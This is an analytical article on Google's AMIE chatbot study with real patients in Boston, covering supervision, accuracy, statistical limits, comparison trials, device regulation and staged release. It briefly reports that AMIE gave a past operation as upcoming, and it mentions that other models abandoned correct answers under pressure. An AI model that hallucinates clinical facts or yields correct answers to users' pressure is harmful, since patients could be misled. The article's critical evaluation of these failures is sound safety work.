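Google first tried AMIE with real patients between April and November 2025 at a large primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Brodeur and colleagues posted the results as a preprint in March 2026, and *The Lancet* published them on 8 October. All the patients had booked urgent-care visits, which at this practice are prompt appointments for new problems that aren't emergencies.

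### How the Boston study worked

Each patient chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before the visit. In this study, AMIE was a scaffold around unchanged Gemini 2.5 models. It took a history, asked the patient to correct its summary, and then presented possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. If the patient asked, it also presented next steps. The research staff sent the transcript and summary to the doctor before the visit.

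One of seven physicians watched each chat over a video call in which the patient shared their screen. The physician was ready to stop the chat if they saw a risk of harm or significant distress, or if the patient asked.

After each chat, the supervisor spoke to the patient to answer questions and correct any mistakes. After a pilot with the first ten patients, the hospital paused recruitment until it had read all the transcripts.

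The system was developed from multimodal AMIE, but patients in the study could send only text. The study therefore provides no evidence about how the system handles photographs, heart tracings or documents from real patients.

### Who took part

The practice scheduled 1,452 urgent-care visits during the study, and 140 eligible patients agreed by phone to take part. A total of 114 started a chat and 100 finished it. Of the 14 who didn't finish, seven dropped out because of protocol deviations or technical trouble on their side, five because the system failed, and two because they had problems that the study excluded, one related to pregnancy and one to mental health. Two of the 100 who finished missed their appointment with the doctor, which left 98 for the analysis.

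The study excluded children, patients with a known pregnancy or a mental health complaint, people whose record didn't list English as their primary language, and anyone the clinic's triage staff thought needed emergency care. According to the trial's registration, as copied by the website Syfrah, it also excluded follow-up visits and visits to establish care. Patients also needed a laptop or desktop computer, because the supervision didn't work on a phone.

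These rules produced a younger group than the practice usually sees. People over 60 made more than half of its urgent-care visits, but only 39% of the participants were known to be 50 or older. Supervisors said older patients often needed long chats, because they typed slowly or had long lists of medicines and complicated histories. A system has more chances to miss something in a longer history, so the patients left out may have been the harder cases.

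A service with the same limits could face cases like the two late exclusions, in which the clinic had recorded a different reason for the visit from the one the patient wanted to discuss. At the same rate of 2 in 114, a service with 10,000 patients would see about 175 such cases. Without a supervisor, the system itself would have to detect that it shouldn't continue.

### Corrections without a stop

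No supervisor stopped a chat, but supervisors did add information. The preprint describes three such remarks. One clarified a patient's symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, another clarified when a patient should seek emergency care, and the third corrected AMIE for treating a past operation as upcoming.

Reports of the *Lancet* paper give higher numbers than the preprint. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* mentions one hallucination and five cases that needed clinical clarification. Digital Trends' *A clinical study with Google’s special chatbot shows a strong future* says that supervisors added missing clinical information in those five chats. The hallucination is almost certainly the operation date, because the Hungarian news site Portfolio describes it as a past date given as a future one. The preprint's other two remarks are presumably among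 the five clarifications, which would leave three that the preprint didn't count.

The journal's count is the better one to use because it is later and less favorable to the system. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) puts the total at "as many as six" chats, which allows for one chat having both problems. Six out of 98 is about 6%, but with so few patients the true rate could be roughly 2% to 13%.

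Two of the three remarks in the preprint concerned emergencies. The first patient did not have the dangerous condition, but somebody had to ask to find that out. The second might have gone home without clear instructions on when to get help. Neither chat counted as a safety stop, because the supervisor could correct the problem by talking to the patient. The number of stops therefore measures how often a supervised chat had to end. Anyone running a service without a supervisor would also need to know how often a chat omitted a question or warning about a danger.

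### What no events in 100 chats means

Even if the number of stops were the right measure, 100 chats are too few to show that serious events are rare. As with the simulated cases, the upper limit is the rate at which a system would still have a 5% chance of getting through without an event. For n chats, that rate p comes from

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

and for large n it is close to 3 divided by n.

| Chats without an event | Highest true rate that still fits (95% bound) |
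|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

To show that the event rate is below 1 in 1,000 chats, researchers would need about 3,000 chats with no events, or about 4,700 with one event.

The first row of the table matters because the Boston study used two models. After 50 chats, the team switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had become too slow on the research computers, to the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. Brodeur and colleagues expected minimal loss of performance, but their main results combine the chats from both models. For either model alone, the true rate of safety stops could be almost 6%.

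The calculation also assumes that supervisors notice every event. If they noticed only half, the bound for 100 chats would double to 6%. The bound applies only to patients like those in the study. Since AMIE and the supervisors sent nobody to emergency care, the study provides no upper bound on how often AMIE would miss an emergency.

Running more chats at the same clinic would be a slow way to measure how often the system misses emergencies. If 1 patient in 100 had an emergency that triage had missed, 3,000 chats would include about 30 emergencies. A system that recognised all 30 could still miss almost 10% of such emergencies in the long run. Researchers therefore need to study emergencies separately, for example by having a supervised system interview patients who are already in an emergency department.

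Brodeur and colleagues conclude that these conversations are "safe and feasible" in a busy primary care practice. The evidence for feasibility is good, since 100 of the 114 patients who started a chat completed it. "Safe" is too strong for a system that a physician watched throughout and corrected in up to six chats. Patients also knew that someone was watching, which Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge probably discouraged them from challenging AMIE with things they had read online. The study therefore hardly tested how AMIE responds to the kind of pressure that made other models abandon correct answers.

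### Diagnoses and plans

Three physicians reviewed each patient's record eight weeks after the visit and decided on the final diagnosis without seeing AMIE's list of possible diagnoses. AMIE had ranked that diagnosis, or one very close to it, first in 55 of 98 cases (56%), in its top three in about 75% and in its top seven in 90%.

The 90% figure depends on long lists, and every list of seven contains several diseases the patient doesn't have. One doctor reported that a patient seemed more anxious after AMIE listed lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, as a possibility. A clinician can keep such a possibility in mind without mentioning it until a test makes it likely. AMIE gave patients the list up to five days before they could discuss it with a doctor.

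AMIE may also have influenced the final diagnoses against which the team judged it. Many of the doctors had read its list of possible diagnoses before seeing the patient, and in 52 of the 98 cases no test confirmed the diagnosis. If the doctor adopted AMIE's suggestion and the symptoms then went away, the record would show that suggestion as the final diagnosis, whether or not it was correct. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher in these 52 cases, which is consistent with such influence, but the difference wasn't significant.

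Even a large dataset may not show how accurate an AI system is. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, reports that clinicians chose a diagnosis from an AI system's list in 84.2% of 102,059 virtual primary care visits. The review treats this figure as a measure of agreement rather than accuracy because the clinicians had seen the list first.

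AMIE's confidence rose during the chats but had no relationship with accuracy. Chats that ended with a correct list of possible diagnoses tended to have good candidates from the first turn and improved with further questions, while the others didn't improve. A system that stopped asking questions once its confidence reached a threshold would therefore have stopped in both good and bad chats. This is evidence from real patients against using a model's stated confidence as the only rule for when to stop.

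Physicians also compared AMIE's diagnoses and management plans with those of the doctors at the visits, without knowing which were AMIE's. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in how appropriate and safe the plans were, but they rated the doctors' plans significantly more practical and cost-effective.

The comparison was uneven because the doctors could examine the patient, look at the medical record and read AMIE's transcript, while AMIE had only the chat. This makes AMIE's result more impressive, but reading the transcript may also have improved the doctors' results. With 98 patients, the lack of a significant difference in safety doesn't establish that the plans were equally safe.

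The raters may also have recognised AMIE's work more often than the overall figure suggests. They guessed the source correctly in 59% of all cases, but they made a guess in only 84%, so about 70% of their guesses were right. The study assessed AMIE's full management plans only on paper. Neither patients nor doctors saw them, and nobody's treatment depended on them.

### What the patients and doctors thought

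Patients' attitudes to AI became more positive after the chat and stayed that way after the visit. However, fewer than half thought the system would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest and trustworthy. They also rated the system lower than actors did in earlier AMIE studies, which is another reason to discount the opinions of simulated patients. According to Portfolio, Adam Rodman, who led the study, said no patient would have trusted the chatbot without a real doctor behind it.

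The doctors returned surveys for 60 visits. In 16 of these, they hadn't had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary. In the other 44, they found the transcript or summary helpful for preparing in 33 visits (the often-repeated 75%) and thought it might have changed what they did in 25. The study can't show how useful AMIE was in the visits without a survey. Several doctors compared AMIE's work with that of a third-year medical student.

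Interviewed doctors also said that patients arrived better organised, which left more time to discuss what to do. This is the main message of Google's announcement, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026). The claim may well be true, but the study had no control group. Patients who volunteer to prepare for a visit may arrive well organised anyway, and writing down their symptoms on paper might have helped them just as much.

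### Trials with a comparison group

A larger trial in China had a control group. The review *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* describes this randomised trial of PreA, a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist and writes a report with suggested diagnoses and tests. The trial randomised 2,138 people at two centres and analysed data from 2,069 of them. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who had used PreA on their own and 4.41 minutes for those who hadn't used it. Patients and the people accompanying them also rated communication with the specialist higher, at 3.99 out of 5 compared with 3.44.

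PreA saved doctors time, but patients spent about 3.5 minutes with the chatbot, so their total time rose from 4.4 minutes to about 6.6. That may be worthwhile where specialists are scarce. The specialists found PreA's reports more helpful than those in the control group, but the control reports contained only the patient's age and sex. A paper questionnaire would have been a more demanding comparison. Consultations can also get shorter and communication can improve while more diagnoses are missed, so a safety trial has to measure what happens to patients afterwards.

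Portfolio reports that Google has started a nationwide trial in the United States comparing visits with and without AI assistance, but Báo Mới's *Thử nghiệm chatbot AI hỗ trợ bác sĩ*, from Vietnam, describes the trial as still to come. If it assigns patients at random and follows them for long enough, it could show whether AMIE improves their care, which the Boston study couldn't do.

A trial in Kenya shows roughly how large such a study has to be. It included over 9,600 patients and tested a tool that advises clinicians rather than talking to patients. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients in one group and 2.0% in the other. If the groups were about the same size, chance could easily explain this gap, and the true difference could be as much as 0.8 percentage points in the same direction or 0.4 in the other. The trial therefore rules out a large effect on treatment failure but not a modest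 benefit or harm.

The Kenyan result can't be carried over to a chatbot for patients. A clinician can examine the patient and ignore a bad suggestion, although clinicians often failed to ignore them in earlier experiments with planted errors. A patient alone with a chatbot has much less to check its advice against. The same model could therefore do more harm when patients use it directly, or more good where they have no clinician to see.

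Detecting rare harms requires even larger trials. Researchers would need about 23,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that a chatbot doubles serious harm from 1 to 2 patients in 1,000. Companies must continue counting harms after release because few will run a trial of that size beforehand.

### When a chatbot becomes a medical device

A hospital's ethics committee approved the Boston study, which allowed the team to try AMIE on patients who had consented. But a company that wants to sell such a system has to find out whether the law treats it as a medical device.

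In the United States, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers products intended to diagnose disease or other conditions, or to cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 covers software that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, monitoring, prediction or treatment. The UK's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 use a similar definition for Great Britain, while Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation.

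How all three laws apply to a product depends on its intended purpose and not simply on what it can do. In the EU and Great Britain, the main evidence of that purpose is the manufacturer's label, instructions and advertising. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can also consider the product's design and distribution. Products built on the same general-purpose model could therefore have different legal statuses.

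| Product | Is it likely to be a medical device? |
|---|---|
| A general chatbot with no medical claims | Usually not, even if many people ask it about rashes |
| An app advertised as checking moles for cancer | Yes |
| A system like AMIE that interviews patients and lists possible diagnoses | Very probably |
| An assistant that passes a patient's answers to the doctor unchanged | Probably not |
| A health chatbot that interprets symptoms, with a notice that it isn't for diagnosis | It depends on the company's other claims and, in the US, also on the design |

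The last product is the hardest to classify. A notice like the one on ChatGPT Health is evidence of what the company intends, but it shouldn't decide the classification on its own if the company advertises the product as a way for people to find out what their symptoms mean.

In 2016, the US Congress exempted decision-support software that gives recommendations to health professionals, provided they can independently review the basis for those recommendations. The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients or analyses medical images. A chatbot that asks a patient for a photograph of a mole and assesses it would do both, so it wouldn't be exempt.

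Once a product counts as a medical device, the evidence it needs depends on its risk. The EU regulation, as adopted in 2017, puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, which requires an assessment by an outside body. If a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm, the software belongs in the highest class. In the US, many devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an existing one, often without a new clinical trial. A device with no equivalent needs a fuller review. Approval alone doesn't mean that anyone ran a randomised trial, so buyers should ask what evidence the regulator saw.

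### What the law leaves uncovered

The largest regulatory gap concerns ordinary chatbots. Someone who asks one about chest pain may get the same answer from the same model as they would from an approved medical app, but the chatbot's company may never have had to show that the answer is safe. Companies also have a legal reason to say less about medical use, because medical claims bring duties that they would otherwise avoid.

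There is a reasonable case for not regulating general chatbots as medical devices. If every model that can discuss a rash were a medical device, regulators would have to approve products that people mostly use for homework and email. Companies might respond by blocking health questions, including those where a chatbot tells a worried person to go to hospital. But a company can usually tell when its product has become a common source of medical advice. Requiring it to then test how the model handles emergencies, and to publish the results, would address the most dangerous errors without regulating the whole product as a device.

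Another gap arises when a doctor pastes a patient's history into a general chatbot and asks for a diagnosis, a use the chatbot's maker never intended. The doctor remains responsible for the patient, but the chatbot may never have been checked for this task.

Responsibility can also be split when one company builds a medical product on another's model. The manufacturer is normally the company that sells the product under its own name, and it is responsible for the product's safety even if the provider changes the model. Before seeking approval, the manufacturer therefore needs a contract that requires the provider to keep the model version unchanged or give enough notice for the manufacturer to repeat its tests.

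### Stages of release

Regulatory approval is often a single decision, but evidence about a clinical chatbot accumulates gradually. A sensible release would remove one safeguard at a time, and only after showing that patients are safe without it. The table gives one way to do this. Its numbers are judgements that a hospital or regulator could reasonably change.

| Stage | What protects the patient | Evidence needed before it starts |
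|---|---|---|
| Live supervision | A physician watches every chat and can stop it | Simulations that include emergencies, late red flags and missing images, with no serious failure left unexplained |
| Review before advice | A physician approves any diagnosis or plan before the patient sees it, and an automatic alarm covers emergencies during the chat | About 3,000 watched chats with no serious event, and a separate test of the alarm on several hundred urgent cases |
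| Randomised comparison | The same review, with ordinary care as the control group | A measured rate at which reviewers catch planted errors, and a limit set in advance on how much worse the results may be |
| Limited release without review | Only certain complaints, easy access to a clinician, and regular checks of a sample of chats | A trial in which patients did no worse than that limit, and a further supervised test without prior triage |
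| Wider release | Continued checks and public reporting of serious harm | The same evidence for each new group of patients and each new type of input |

The Boston study belongs to the first stage and supplies 100 of the 3,000 chats. The rest would be expensive but feasible. If each chat takes half an hour, watching 3,000 takes 1,500 hours, which is less than a year's work for one physician. A large company can afford this far more easily than a single clinic.

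Supervisors in those chats should record an event whenever the system would have left a patient in danger if nobody had stepped in. The Boston remarks about emergencies might have counted as events under that definition. The team should write the definition before the first chat, because afterwards it is tempting to decide that a correction was minor.

In the second stage, there is no longer a person who can intervene during the chat. A doctor who reviews the chat afterwards can stop a wrong diagnosis from reaching the patient, but that review comes too late for someone who needs an ambulance. The alarm therefore needs its own test, which should include patients who play down their symptoms, as the users in the WhatsApp simulations did.

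The fourth stage is the largest step, since no clinician sees most of the advice. The clinic in Boston had already sent emergencies elsewhere, which a public service can't rely on. Brodeur and colleagues write that systems acting autonomously would first need studies without such triage. If patients trusted AMIE mainly because a doctor supervised it, some will stop following its advice once the doctor is gone, including advice to go to hospital.

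A release plan needs rules for scaling back as well as expanding. A single serious event should be enough to pause new chats of that type until someone has found the cause. Statistics can then help to decide whether the problem was isolated. For example, if the true rate of serious events were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing four or more in 1,000 chats would be only about 2%, so four events would be strong evidence that the rate is higher.

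Changing the model should also return the system to an earlier stage of testing, though not always to the first. After a switch like the one from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Flash, the team could rerun the simulations and then watch a few hundred chats before removing supervision again. Three hundred chats without an event would only put an upper limit of about 1% on the new model's event rate, so the team would still be relying partly on the old model's record. Adding photographs is a bigger change, because the record contains no evidence about how the system handles them. A version that accepts images should return to live supervision and restart its count of chats from zero.
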